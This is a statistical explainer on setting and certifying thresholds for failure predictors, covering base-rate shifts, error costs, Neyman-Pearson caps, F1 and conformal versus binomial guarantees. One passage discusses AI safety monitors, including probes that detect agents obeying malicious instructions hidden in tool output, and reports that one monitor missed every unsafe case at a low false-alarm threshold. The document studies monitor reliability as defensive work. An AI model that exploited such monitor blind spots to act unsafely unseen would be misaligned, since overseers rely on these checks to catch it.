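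This method relies on the model's probabilities being calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the runs with a predicted failure probability of 30% do fail at the training base rate. In *A Critical Reassessment of the Saerens-Latinne-Decaestecker Algorithm for Posterior Probability Adjustment*, Esuli, Molinari and Sebastiani found in a large set of experiments that the method helped only when there were very few classes and the model was calibrated. Otherwise it could make both the probabilities and the estimated base rate worse. A failure predictor has only two classes, so calibration is the main concern. Classifiers often give overconfident probabilities, as *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes, and need recalibrating before the method is used.

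### When more than the base rate changes

The correction also assumes that both failing and successful runs in use look like their counterparts in training. In *Have I Seen Enough?*, Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026) report a case where this probably didn't hold. They trained a simple classifier to judge, from a video model's internal activity, whether the video so far contained the evidence needed to answer a question. The evidence was present in 69% of the training cases, but in only 13% of the cases in a different benchmark where they then used the classifier.

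The classifier still ranked cases fairly well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.75, compared with 0.83 for one trained on the new benchmark. But at the old cut-off it predicted yes in 99% of cases, and its accuracy was only 14%. The best cut-off gave an accuracy of 86.8%, slightly below the 86.9% from always predicting no.

The fall in the base rate can't explain all of this. If nothing else had changed, the classifier's average output should have fallen because there were fewer positive cases, but it was 0.94, well above the share of positive cases in training. The new benchmark also defined the task differently, which may have shifted the scores within each class.

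Ben-Ami and colleagues could still correct the cut-off with labels from only eight of the new videos. Shifting the predicted log-odds by a constant brought accuracy to 86.5%. Choosing the cut-off with the highest Peirce's index gave only 69.6% accuracy, because that index ignores the base rate.

Whether the correction is appropriate also depends on why the base rate changed. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, distinguish diagnosis from forecasting. In diagnosis, a disease causes the symptoms. If the disease becomes rarer, patients who have it still show the same symptoms, so the correction applies. In forecasting, the observed conditions affect the outcome. If those conditions become less common, the outcome does too, but its probability under any given conditions stays the same, so the correction does not apply.

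The base rate of failures can change because the mix of conditions changes, even when the risk in each condition stays the same. Suppose a drone crashes on 40% of flights through cluttered spaces and 2% of flights through open ones. If half of the training flights are through cluttered spaces, the base rate is 21%. If the drone then moves to an area where only 10% of flights are cluttered, the base rate falls to 5.8%. The risk on a cluttered flight is still 40%, so a predictor that learned this needs no correction. Applying the base-rate correction formula anyway would reduce its estimate to about 13%, and with a cut-off of 30%, it would stop warning about the most dangerous flights.

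## Weighting the errors or capping one of them

The one-half rule treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. A designer who disagrees can weight each error by how bad it is, give the FNR and the FPR equal weight, or cap one rate and make the other as low as possible. Under each of these rules, the predictor still warns when the probability of failure is above a cut-off, but the cut-off differs.

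### The uniform-noise example

Farid and colleagues show the problem with overall error in an example simple enough to work through under every rule. Each run has one observation, o, and some noise that isn't given to the predictor. Both are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The run fails if their sum is at least c, so raising c makes failures rarer.

Given o, the run fails if the noise is at least c − o. When c − o lies between −1 and 1, this has probability

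η(o) = (1 + o − c)/2

This is above 1/2 when o is above c, so the predictor with the lowest overall error warns when o > c. For c between 0 and 1, integrating over o gives a base rate of (2 − c)²/8. Missed failures make up 1/8 of all runs, and false alarms make up (1 − c²)/8. The FNR is therefore 1/(2 − c)², and the overall error is 1/4 − c²/8.

| c | Base rate | FNR | FPR | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
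| 0 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 28.1% | 44.4% | 13.0% | 21.9% |
| 1 | 12.5% | 100% | 0% | 12.5% |

The overall error halves while the FNR rises from 25% to 100%. Misses are 12.5% of all runs at every value of c in the table. At c = 1, failures are also 12.5% of all runs, so the predictor misses every failure.

Varying c changes the observations in failing runs as well as the proportions of failures and successes, although Farid and colleagues write that it changes only the proportions. At c = 0, a quarter of the failing runs have a negative observation. At c = 1 none do, because the noise is never large enough to make the observation negative. The example therefore changes both the base rate and how well the observation separates failures from successes.

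To isolate the effect of the base rate, we can keep the failing and successful runs from c = 1 and mix them in equal numbers. The best threshold on o is then 1/4, and the FNR is 6.25%. If we change only the base rate, lowering it from 50% to 12.5%, the best threshold rises to 1 and the FNR rises to 100%. The paper's conclusion holds, and the effect of the base rate alone is larger than the original example suggests.

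From here on, c = 1. The probability of failure is o/2 when o is positive and zero otherwise. A predictor that warns when o is above a threshold t, between 0 and 1, has

FNR = t² and FPR = (1 − t)(3 − t)/7

### Putting a cost on each error

Let c_FP be the cost of a false alarm and c_FN the cost of a miss. Warning on a run has an expected cost of (1 − η)c_FP, and not warning has an expected cost of η c_FN. Warning is cheaper when

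η > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

Elkan derives this cut-off, which is 50% when a miss and a false alarm are equally bad and 10% when a miss is nine times as bad. In the uniform-noise example, a 10% cut-off means warning when o is above 0.2, which gives an FNR of 4% and an FPR of 32%.

The two costs have to measure the difference a warning makes. Suppose that stopping a drone always loses the mission, and that a crash loses the mission and does damage worth one more. Missing a failure is then worse than catching it by one mission, and a false alarm is worse than no alarm by one mission, so the right cut-off is 1/2. A designer who ignored the mission lost in a catch would set c_FN to two missions and get a cut-off of 1/3, which stops too many flights.

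Costs can also vary from case to case. In Elkan's example of credit card fraud, refusing a legitimate purchase costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20. If the bank approves a purchase, it earns 2% of the value if the purchase is legitimate and loses the full value if it is fraudulent. The bank should refuse a $100 purchase when the probability of fraud is above about 15%, and a $1,000 purchase when it is above about 4%.

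Giving misses a fixed weight relative to false alarms doesn't keep the FNR low as failures become rarer. In the earlier example, successful runs have scores distributed as N(0,1) and failing runs as N(2,1). If a miss is weighted nine times as heavily as a false alarm and 1% of runs fail, the threshold that minimizes the weighted error still misses 58% of failures. That threshold is the right choice if the weights are right, but a designer who picked nine as a rough way of saying that misses matter more may be surprised by the result.

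Often nobody knows the costs. Feng, Zhou and Tong (2020) note in *Imbalanced classification* that assigning them can be difficult or even immoral, for example when the error is telling a seriously ill patient that they are healthy. Li, Tong and Li (2020) report in *Bridging Cost-sensitive and Neyman-Pearson Paradigms for Asymmetric Binary Classification* that many studies choose costs arbitrarily, while others try a range of costs until the rate of the more serious error falls below a target on the evaluation data. Designers who take the second approach care about the target and use the costs only to reach it.

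### Giving the two rates equal weight

Farid and colleagues generalise overall error by replacing the class shares with weights that the designer chooses:

weighted error = (1 − λ) × FNR + λ × FPR

Setting λ to the share of successful runs gives overall error again. For any λ, the best rule warns when the likelihood ratio, f₁/f₀, is above λ/(1 − λ).

These weights apply to rates, so they are not the same as costs per run. Suppose a designer chooses weights of 0.3 for false alarms and 0.7 for misses. If these are treated as costs per run, the cut-off on the probability of failure is 30%, and the FNR in the uniform-noise example is 36%. If they are applied to the two rates, the cut-off is about 6% and the FNR is 1.3%. Li and colleagues point out that papers on cost-sensitive methods use both conventions.

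With λ = 1/2, the weighted error is the average of the FNR and the FPR, called the balanced error. One minus this is the balanced accuracy. Minimising the balanced error is the same as maximising Peirce's index, 1 − FNR − FPR. The best rule warns whenever the evidence is more common among failures than among successes, or equivalently when

η > π

In the uniform-noise example, π is 1/8, so the rule warns when o is above 1/4. Its FNR is 6.25% and its FPR is about 29.5%.

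As with Peirce's index, a detector that always warns or never warns scores no better than chance, so balanced accuracy is useful for comparing detectors when one outcome is rare. Agia reports it when a test set has clearly unequal numbers of failures and successes. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) also uses it and warns against judging detectors by speed alone, since one that raises an alarm at the start of every run would be fast but useless.

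Equal weighting gives the best threshold when a miss is (1 − π)/π times as harmful as a false alarm. That is 7 times as harmful in the uniform-noise example, 99 times if 1% of runs fail and 999 times if 0.1% do. That assumption is strong, because failures don't become more harmful just because they are rare. Feng and colleagues mention setting the ratio of harms to the ratio of the class sizes when the real harms are unknown, but this amounts to equal weighting and has the same problem.

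Holzmann and Klar (2024), in *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems*, also consider it a drawback that the likelihood-ratio cut-off stays at 1 however rare the positive class is. With the two normal score distributions, equal weighting gives the fixed threshold of 1 discussed earlier, which catches most failures but produces many more false alarms.

Designers can weight errors unequally to limit false alarms. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes, small classifiers that use a language model's internal activity to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers choose the threshold that minimises a weighted combination of error rates, with the most weight on false alarms for ordinary requests unrelated to cybersecurity. This makes sense if such requests vastly outnumber attacks, because even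 a small FPR would then affect many users.

### Capping one rate

A designer may find it easier to say "miss at most 5% of failures" than to name a cost. Neyman–Pearson classification sets a limit like this on one error rate and minimises the other. *Performance measures for Neyman-Pearson classification* (Scott, 2005) caps the FPR and minimises the FNR, but the roles can be reversed. The method doesn't require costs or the base rate. Scott considers this especially important when the training data has an unrepresentative mix of classes, as in a research hospital, where sick people are more common than in the general population.

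By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best rule is again a cut-off on the likelihood ratio. Suppose warnings must cover 95% of failing runs and as few successful runs as possible. Warning on evidence x adds f₁(x) to the share of failures caught and f₀(x) to the FPR. To reach 95% with the lowest FPR, we start with the evidence that has the highest ratio f₁/f₀ and work downwards. The cut-off is the ratio at which the share of failures caught reaches 95%.

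In the uniform-noise example, an FNR of 5% requires t² = 0.05, so the threshold t on o is 0.224. The FPR is then about 31% and the overall error about 28%. The table compares this rule with the others.

| Rule | Warn when o is above | FNR | FPR | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest overall error | 1 (never) | 100% | 0% | 12.5% |
| FPR capped at 5% | 0.838 | 70.2% | 5% | 13.2% |
| Equal weights | 0.25 | 6.25% | 29.5% | 26.6% |
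| FNR capped at 5% | 0.224 | 5% | 30.8% | 27.6% |
| Miss costs nine times a false alarm | 0.2 | 4% | 32% | 28.5% |

The predictor with an FNR of 5% has more than twice the overall error of one that never warns.

A cap still implies a relative weight for each error. Li and colleagues note that when the true distributions are known, each cap corresponds to a ratio of weights that gives the same classifier. Here, capping the FNR at 5% is equivalent to weighting a miss about 7.9 times as heavily as a false alarm. If only 1% of runs failed and the two classes otherwise stayed the same, the cap would give the same threshold, but the implied ratio would be about 112. An operator who thinks that ratio is too high should loosen the cap.

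A cap on one rate also does not limit the other. A predictor that always warns has an FNR of zero and so meets any cap on misses, while one that never warns meets any cap on false alarms. A claim that a predictor misses at most 5% of failures is therefore of little use unless its FPR is also given.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, reports on a monitor that used a language model's internal activity to predict whether an agent would follow a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output. The monitor ranked attempts well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.92. But with the threshold set to cap the false-alarm rate at 5%, it met the cap and detected none of the 38 test cases in which the agent did something unsafe. Performance at a threshold near the top of the score range depends on only a small part of the ROC curve, which the area under the whole curve barely reflects.

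Gao's results on two other benchmarks are better but show the same gap. Monitors with areas under the curve of 0.96 and 0.94 caught 64% and 72% of positive cases at thresholds set for 5% false alarms. Gao also found that a cap can fail on new data. On the prompt-injection test, two thresholds set for 10% false alarms gave about 19% and 20%, so a cap needs a proof that accounts for the limited data used to set the threshold.

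The threshold also depends on what the designer optimises under the cap. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) caps the FPR at 10% and, in one protocol, maximises a score that credits only flags raised in the right part of a session. This can produce a stricter threshold than the cap requires, which improves the timing of flags but catches fewer harmful sessions.

Even with both rates reported, it may not be obvious which predictor is better. Scott argues against automatically rejecting one whose measured rate is slightly above the cap, because the excess may be due to chance, and a small excess may be worth accepting for a large improvement in the other rate. Scott proposes a score that penalises only the excess, relative to the size of the cap. For a cap α on the FNR, the score is

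max(FNR − α, 0)/α + FPR

where lower is better. With a cap of 5%, a predictor with an FNR of 5% and an FPR of 31% scores 0.31. One with an FNR of 5.5% and an FPR of 20% scores 0.30, so it is slightly better despite exceeding the cap. If its FNR were 10%, its score would be 1.20.

None of these rules can remove the overlap between the two classes. In the uniform-noise example, no threshold gets both error rates below 20%. Kramár and colleagues improve the evidence instead, by using the probe's classification for clear cases and sending the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to a larger language model. The combination had a lower weighted error than either classifier alone, although the error bars were wide.

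### Why F1 and similar scores don't solve the problem

People often evaluate predictors of rare events with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Here TP, FP and FN are the numbers of catches, false alarms and misses. The score ignores true negatives, so a predictor gets no credit for the many successful runs on which it correctly gives no warning, and one that never warns scores zero.

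F1 still leads to more misses as failures become rarer. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, show that if the predicted probabilities are calibrated, the best cut-off is half the highest F1 that the predictor can achieve. F1's denominator is the number of warnings plus the number of failures, so warning on one more run with failure probability p adds 2p to the expected numerator and 1 to the denominator. This raises the score only if 2p is more than the current F1.

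In the uniform-noise example, the highest F1 is 0.5, so the cut-off is a 25% probability of failure, which corresponds to predicting failure when o is above 0.5. The FNR is 25% and the FPR is about 18%. This is a reasonable compromise, but it comes from the formula for F1, not from a judgement about how bad each error is.

As failures become rarer, the highest achievable F1 usually falls, and the probability cut-off falls with it. If the cut-off falls more slowly than the base rate, a warning requires increasingly strong evidence. Holzmann and Klar calculated the best cut-offs for normal distributions, including a pair equivalent to N(0,1) and N(2,1). The table gives their likelihood-ratio cut-offs for F1 alongside those for overall error, with the FNR each implies.

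| Base rate | Cut-off for lowest overall error | FNR | Cut-off for highest F1 | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 54% | 4.0 | 38% |
| 1% | 99 | 90% | 19 | 68% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 99.3% | 69 | 87% |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 99.98% | 215 | 95% |

F1 slows the rise in the FNR but doesn't stop it. For these distributions, the cut-off grows without limit as the base rate approaches zero. Equal weighting would keep the cut-off at 1 and the FNR at 16% in every row.

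Other popular scores have similar problems. The Jaccard index, TP/(TP + FP + FN), always has the same best threshold as F1. Gilbert proposed it in 1884 as the "ratio of verification" for Finley's tornado forecasts. For Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, the cut-off also grows without limit. For the Matthews correlation coefficient, the correlation between predictions and outcomes, it approaches a finite value that can be very large. In a simulation by Holzmann and Klar, the classifier with the highest Matthews coefficient missed 23% of positive cases when positives made up 30% of the data, and 69% when they made up 1%.

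Holzmann and Klar propose modified versions of these scores that put an upper limit on the cut-off. At a base rate of 1% in the same simulation, one modified Matthews coefficient reduced the share missed from 69% to 30%. But the designer has to choose a parameter that sets the limit, and a larger value brings the score closer to Peirce's index. Choosing this parameter is another way of deciding how many false alarms to accept for each extra failure caught.

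Tuning a predictor for F1 can also make it warn too often. Lipton and colleagues prove that a predictor with no information, which gives every run the same probability of failure, maximises its expected F1 by warning on every run, however rare failures are. At a base rate of 1%, this gives an F1 of about 0.02, compared with zero for never warning. They point out that a system that assigns subject labels to medical articles could have this problem. If it lost the information it needed to recognise a rare label, tuning for F1 on each label separately would make it apply that label very often.

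The best decision for one run can also depend on the other runs in the batch. Lipton and colleagues consider a case with a 10% probability of being positive. If that is the highest probability in the batch, the F1 rule predicts positive. If many other cases each have a probability of 50%, the highest F1 is about 2/3, so the cut-off is about 1/3 and the rule predicts negative for this case. Whether a drone with a 10% risk of crashing should land would then depend on how risky the other flights are.

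## How many observed failures it takes to bound the false-negative rate

A cap such as "miss at most 5% of failures" applies to future failures, but a developer can only count misses among failures that have already happened. Only a failing run can produce a miss, so the number of failures in the data limits what anyone can prove about the FNR, however many runs there are in total.

The table of 1,000 invented runs contains 980 successes but only 20 failures, so it bounds the FPR more tightly than the FNR. The exact method described below gives upper limits, each with 95% confidence, of 6.3% for the FPR and 46% for the FNR. The observed rates were 5% and 25%.

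### A predictor fixed in advance

Suppose the developer settles the predictor and its threshold before looking at the test failures, and the n test failures are independent draws from the kind of failure that will occur in use. The predictor then misses each one with the same probability, its FNR. If the FNR were ε or more, the chance of catching all n would be at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. A perfect result is good evidence for a lower FNR if this chance is no more than some small δ, which requires

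n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε)

For a limit of 5% with 95% confidence, ε and δ are both 0.05, and the formula gives 58.4, so the developer needs 59 failures. For a limit of 1%, the developer needs 299. At 95% confidence, the number needed is approximately 3/ε.

δ, here 5%, is the maximum chance that a predictor whose FNR is above the limit passes the test. The probability that a predictor that passed is above the limit can be different, because it also depends on how good such predictors usually are.

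Dividing by the base rate gives the number of runs that produce enough failures on average.

| Limit on FNR | Failures needed, with no misses | Runs at a 10% base rate | Runs at 1% | Runs at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 290 | 2,900 | 29,000 |
| 5% | 59 | 590 | 5,900 | 59,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 2,990 | 29,900 | 299,000 |

The number of failures varies by chance, so at a base rate of 1%, a developer needs about 7,200 runs to be 95% sure of observing at least 59.

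If the predictor misses k of the n failures, the limit is the value of ε at which k or fewer misses would have probability δ:

Σ C(n, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ, summing from i = 0 to k

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i failures out of n. Clopper and Pearson published this method in 1934. It is exact in that it does not approximate the binomial distribution. The next table shows how many failures it takes to bound the FNR at 5% for a given number of misses.

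| Misses | Failures needed | Observed FNR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 0% |
| 1 | 93 | 1.1% |
| 2 | 124 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 153 | 2.0% |
| 5 | 208 | 2.4% |

A test with only 59 failures is hard to pass. A predictor with a true FNR of 2%, well within the limit, would catch all 59 only 30% of the time. The same predictor would pass a test with 208 failures and up to five misses allowed about 76% of the time. The developer also has to choose the size of the test beforehand. A developer who plans for 59 failures, sees one miss and then continues to 93 gives the predictor a second chance to pass. If the true FNR is 5%, this raises the chance of wrongly passing from about 5% to 7.5%.

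The detector that Rao and colleagues tested on simulated tabletop tasks missed about 9 of 58 failures. If those failures weren't used to design the detector, we can be 95% confident that its false-negative rate is at most about 26%.

### Why matching the target on the data is not enough

Developers often use the same failures to set the threshold and to estimate the FNR. A natural rule is to raise the threshold until the observed FNR reaches the target, which keeps false alarms as low as the target allows. With 200 failures and a target of 5%, this rule leaves 10 failures below the threshold. The true FNR then has a 58% probability of being above 5%, because the observed rate is only an estimate and the rule leaves no margin for sampling error.

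In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) used the same two normal distributions as earlier, N(0,1) and N(2,1), to demonstrate the problem. They drew 1,000 datasets of 1,000 cases each and set a threshold on each dataset so that the observed error in the protected class was at most 5%. Only about half of the thresholds had a true error below 5%. Cross-validation, which averages the error over several parts of the data, did no better.

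Zhou and Wang (2026) found similar results for a related error rate in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*. They studied systems that either accept an input or refer it to a person, and set a limit on the share of accepted inputs that the system got wrong. For a failure predictor, this would be the share of runs without a warning that fail, which, unlike the FNR, depends on the base rate. With 200 calibration cases and a limit of 5%, thresholds chosen using the observed error rate exceeded the limit in 49% to 73% of simulated trials. Thresholds chosen using the exact binomial bound, corrected for the search over many thresholds, never exceeded it, but they accepted fewer than 1% of the inputs.

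Fitting the score to the same data used to set the threshold makes the problem worse. Huang (2026), in *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification*, studied classifiers that combine several medical measurements and must catch 95% of cases in the priority class. When the same data determined both the combination and the threshold, the classifiers caught less than 95% of new cases even on average, because the fitting procedure tends to select combinations that happened to do well on those data. If the developer trains the score on separate data, only the threshold remains to be set, and that problem has an exact solution.

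### The order-statistic algorithm

Tong, Feng and Li call the error they limit the "type I error", a term that usually means a false alarm. They use it to mean classifying a case from class 0 as class 1, where class 0 is whichever class the user most wants to protect. For a failure predictor, class 0 is the failures, so their type I error is the FNR. In their paper, high scores indicate class 1, which here would mean non-failures. The following description of the algorithm instead uses high scores for failure, as in the earlier examples.

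1. Split the labelled failures at random into two halves, and train the score on one half together with the successes.
2. Compute the scores of the n failures in the other half, the calibration failures, and sort them from lowest to highest.
3. For k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, compute v(k), the probability that k or fewer of n independent events occur when each has probability ε.
4. Find the largest k for which v(k) is at most δ, and set the threshold at the (k + 1)th lowest score, which leaves k calibration failures below it.

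To see why this works, let q be the score that separates the lowest-scoring share ε of all future failures from the rest. The FNR can exceed ε only if the threshold is above q, which requires that at most k of the n calibration failures score q or lower. Each failure does so independently with probability ε, so the probability that at most k do is v(k). Tied scores can only lower this probability. The proof doesn't assume anything about how the scores are distributed or how well they predict failure.

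The sum v(k) is the same one that Clopper and Pearson's method uses, so the numbers in the table of misses apply here too. With 59 calibration failures, the threshold has to be at the lowest score among them. With 93, one failure can lie below the threshold. With 200, four can, which is an observed FNR of 2%, where the natural rule would have allowed 5%. Setting a single threshold from the calibration failures therefore takes no more failures than testing a threshold fixed in advance. Training takes additional failures, so if half are used for training, about 118 are needed to leave 59 for calibration.

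In the simulation where half of the natural thresholds were too high, at least 95% of the thresholds chosen by Tong and colleagues' algorithm met the 5% limit. The algorithm can also repeat the random split several times and combine the resulting classifiers by vote, but the proof covers only a single split.

The paper gives two further minimum sample sizes but swaps them. The correct values are 29 failures for a limit of 10% with 95% confidence, and 45 failures for a limit of 5% with 90% confidence.

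Real datasets can easily contain too few failures. Tong, Feng and Li applied their method to records from the Early Warning Project, which assesses the risk that a state will begin a mass killing. Only 60 of 6,365 observations preceded one, leaving about 30 for calibration after the split. For the best of three models, they suggested limiting missed mass killings to 20%, with 90% confidence, if analysts would accept false alarms in up to 40% of the other cases.

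Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, describe a lung cancer dataset with only 31 cases of the rarer type, about half of the 59 required for a 5% limit. They avoid this minimum by assuming that the measurements in each class are normally distributed with the same covariances, and calculating the threshold from the fitted distributions. But the guarantee then depends on that assumption holding in the tail of the distribution, where 31 cases provide little evidence for checking it.

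### Conformal calibration on failures

*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) shows that 30 observed failures can be enough to tune a warning system to a provable false-negative rate of 5%, with a different kind of guarantee. The paper uses conformal prediction, a family of methods that compare a new case with past cases by rank, and ranks a new run only against past failures.

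The algorithm uses a model to predict what will happen next and a function to turn the prediction into a score. Among the n calibration failures, it counts those that look more dangerous than the new run, breaking ties at random. It then adds one, divides by n + 1, and warns if the result is at most 1 − ε, where the developer chooses ε. It therefore withholds the warning only if the new run looks safer than nearly all of the calibration failures.

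The proof relies on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration runs and the new run is equally likely. If the new run is going to fail, its score is then equally likely to have any of the n + 1 possible ranks among the failures. The algorithm gives no warning for a few of the safest-looking ranks, and rounding can add at most one more. The probability of a miss is therefore at most

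ε + 1/(n + 1)

With 30 failures, the second term is 1/31, or 3.2%. To reach a 5% target, the developer sets ε to 1.8%. The algorithm then gives no warning only when the new run looks safer than all 30 failures, which is equivalent to setting the warning threshold at the lowest of their danger scores.

With a 5% FNR target, the algorithm needs at least 20 observed failures to avoid always warning. Luo and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of methods that use only the order of scores, the FPR is at least 1 − (n + 1) × FNR, where n is the number of observed failures. With nine failures and an FNR of 5%, the FPR is at least 50%, however good the score is. Unless it always warns, such a method must give no warning for at least one of the ten ranks a new score can take among the nine observed ones, which would miss 10% of failures. To reduce this to 5%, it must warn half of the time at that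 rank anyway.

The algorithm was tested on recordings of real driving. A model called Trajectron++ predicted the paths of nearby vehicles, and the danger score depended on how close they would come to the car, with more weight on those in its direction of travel. Each scene contributed only one path, to avoid correlated examples. The first dataset provided between 50 and 70 dangerous examples, and the second about 50. Over 100 random splits, the average false-negative rate stayed within the bound, and the false-positive rate on the first dataset was well below 1%. Deleting safe examples to change the base rate made little difference, as expected for a threshold that depends only on the failures.

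The second test used simulated attempts by a robot to pick up objects, with a neural network's predicted chance of success as the score. Setting ε to 5% gave an FNR of 5% and an FPR of 11%, while setting it to 10% gave an FNR of 10% and an FPR of 4%. Luo and colleagues then replaced the score with random numbers. The FNR still met the bound, but the FPR rose to between 90% and 95%, because with a random score the system can meet the bound only by warning almost every time.

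### What "5%" means in each guarantee

The conformal bound limits the FNR averaged over all the calibration sets that the developer might have drawn. The order-statistic algorithm limits the FNR of the threshold actually chosen, except with a small probability δ over the draw of calibration data. Huang calls these guarantees "control-in-expectation" and "control-in-probability", respectively.

Both can describe the same threshold. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, give the distribution of a conformal method's success rate across calibration sets, which is a beta distribution. With 30 failures and a threshold at the lowest score, the share of failures caught follows Beta(30, 1). Its mean is 30/31, so the average FNR is 1/31, or 3.2%. (The paper's formula for the mean divides by n + 2, but the divisor should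 be n + 1.)

The FNR for a particular calibration set can be much higher. The probability that none of the 30 calibration failures came from the lowest-scoring 5% of all failures is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. The FNR then exceeds 5% and averages about 8%. The table shows how both guarantees change with the number of calibration failures when the threshold is always set at the lowest score among them.

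| Calibration failures | Average FNR | Chance that the FNR is above 5% | Limit on FNR with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.8% | 36% | 13.9% |
| 30 | 3.2% | 21% | 9.5% |
| 59 | 1.7% | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| 299 | 0.3% | below 0.001% | 1.0% |

With 30 failures, the method misses 3.2% of failures on average across calibration sets, and this particular threshold has an FNR of at most 9.5% with 95% confidence. If "a provable 5%" is read as a claim about the installed system, it is wrong for about one calibration set in five, because the system's FNR is above 5%.

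A method with a low average error rate can still have a much higher one for some training sets. Bian and Barber (2023), in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, describe a method that is wrong about every new case for 5% of training sets and about none for the rest, so its average error is 5%. They prove that some conformal methods that use the same data for training and calibration can come close to this. Methods that calibrate on separate data, as Luo and colleagues do, cannot, because their error rates follow a beta distribution that narrows as the number of observed failures grows.

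For one driving dataset with ε at 4%, Luo and colleagues report that the FNR had a variance of 0.0019 across 100 splits. That is a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points, which is larger than ε. Some of this spread comes from measuring the FNR on a limited number of test failures, but it is still too large to support their conclusion that the spread is small in practice and users need not worry much.

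The appropriate guarantee depends partly on who relies on it. Luo and colleagues point out that an individual driver rarely faces more than one collision, so the average chance of a missed warning may be what matters to that driver. But if a company installs one threshold in a whole fleet and the calibration failures were unrepresentative, every car has the same poor threshold, and the good thresholds that other calibration sets would have produced don't help.

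### The price of high confidence

Luo and colleagues also argue that standard high-confidence methods need far more data than theirs, with the number of failures growing in proportion to 1/ε² rather than 1/ε, even when the developer is only testing a fixed threshold. The 1/ε² rate comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the true FNR, with probability 1 − δ, by the observed FNR plus √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), where n is the number of observed failures. Even with no misses, proving a limit of ε this way takes ln(1/δ)/(2ε²) failures.

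The exact binomial method needs far fewer failures, and the number grows in proportion to 1/ε. Zhou and Wang make the same comparison for accepted inputs and find that the exact requirement is smaller, at about 2ε times the other. The table gives the smallest number of failures needed for each guarantee. The last two columns use 95% confidence.

| Limit on FNR | Average guarantee | High confidence, exact binomial | High confidence, Hoeffding |
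|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 29 | 150 |
| 5% | 20 | 59 | 600 |
| 1% | 100 | 299 | 14,979 |

Luo and colleagues describe Hoeffding's bound as the tightest possible up to constants, which is fair for error rates near 50%, where chance variation is greatest. The observed rate varies much less when the true rate is close to zero, and Hoeffding's inequality doesn't account for this. They are right that 30 failures cannot prove an FNR below 5% with high confidence. But for any small limit on the FNR, a guarantee with 95% confidence takes about three times as many failures as an average guarantee, whereas their formula implies 30 times as many for a 5% limit and 150 times for a 1% limit.

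These are minimum numbers, and a predictor whose FNR is close to the limit needs many more observed failures. If the observed FNR is 4%, showing that the true FNR is at most 5% takes roughly 1,300 failures.

### An objection to conformal certification

Coppola and Mazo (2025) argue in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* that several papers on robots and control systems misused conformal prediction to certify safety. Those papers used training-conditional conformal prediction, a version with a high-confidence guarantee, to bound the probability that a fixed system fails.

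Coppola and Mazo object to what the guarantee covers. A conformal method outputs a set of possible outcomes and guarantees that the set usually contains the true one. In their example, a developer observes two runs, each safe or unsafe. At one setting, the method predicts "safe" if at least one run was safe. If both were unsafe, it predicts "safe or unsafe", which is always correct but uninformative.

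Suppose the developer wants to show that at most 50% of runs are unsafe, but the true share is 60%. The theorem guarantees that with probability at least 25%, the predicted set will be correct for at least half of new runs. This holds only because both observed runs are unsafe 36% of the time, and the method then makes the empty prediction. Whenever it predicts "safe", it is right for only 40% of new runs. So when the method predicts "safe", the developer can't conclude with 25% confidence that at most half of runs are unsafe. Coppola and Mazo recommend binomial methods such as Clopper and Pearson's, which estimate the failure probability directly.

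The objection does not apply if a developer decides beforehand to claim a limit of 50% only when the method predicts "safe", and to claim nothing otherwise. If the true share is above 50%, the developer then makes a false claim at most 75% of the time, which is what 25% confidence means. Used this way, the conformal theorem is a crude binomial test with the permitted number of unsafe runs fixed in advance. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) reports a similar overlap between training-conditional conformal prediction and scenario optimisation. The two methods give the same numerical bound, but the paper interprets one as a statement about the procedure before seeing the data and the other as a statement about the result afterwards.

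The objection also doesn't apply to the warning system of Luo and colleagues, which adjusts its threshold to the data rather than estimating the FNR of a fixed predictor. When there are too few failures, the system warns about everything, which is the counterpart of the empty prediction and results in a high FPR. The objection would apply to a developer who took a finished predictor, recorded only whether it caught or missed each failure, and treated a conformal guarantee as a limit on its FNR.

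Two years before the objection appeared, Luo and colleagues had defended conformal methods by arguing that they require exchangeability, which is a weaker assumption than independence. They write that some guarantee is better than none when the data are not independent. Their example is a warning system calibrated on moments from separate driving scenes and then used on many moments from a single scene. Those later moments are correlated, but each one individually is exchangeable with the calibration data.

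This defence is weaker than it appears, because the exact binomial bound also holds in their example. That bound requires independent calibration failures, which separate scenes provide, and later failures of the same kind. Correlation among the later failures can cluster the misses under either guarantee. The weaker assumption, exchangeability, matters when the calibration failures are dependent. Suppose the calibration failures and the new run all come from one robot picked at random from a production line. The runs share that robot's defects, so across the whole line they are exchangeable but not independent. The average guarantee still holds, but the binomial bound on the FNR for the whole line does not.

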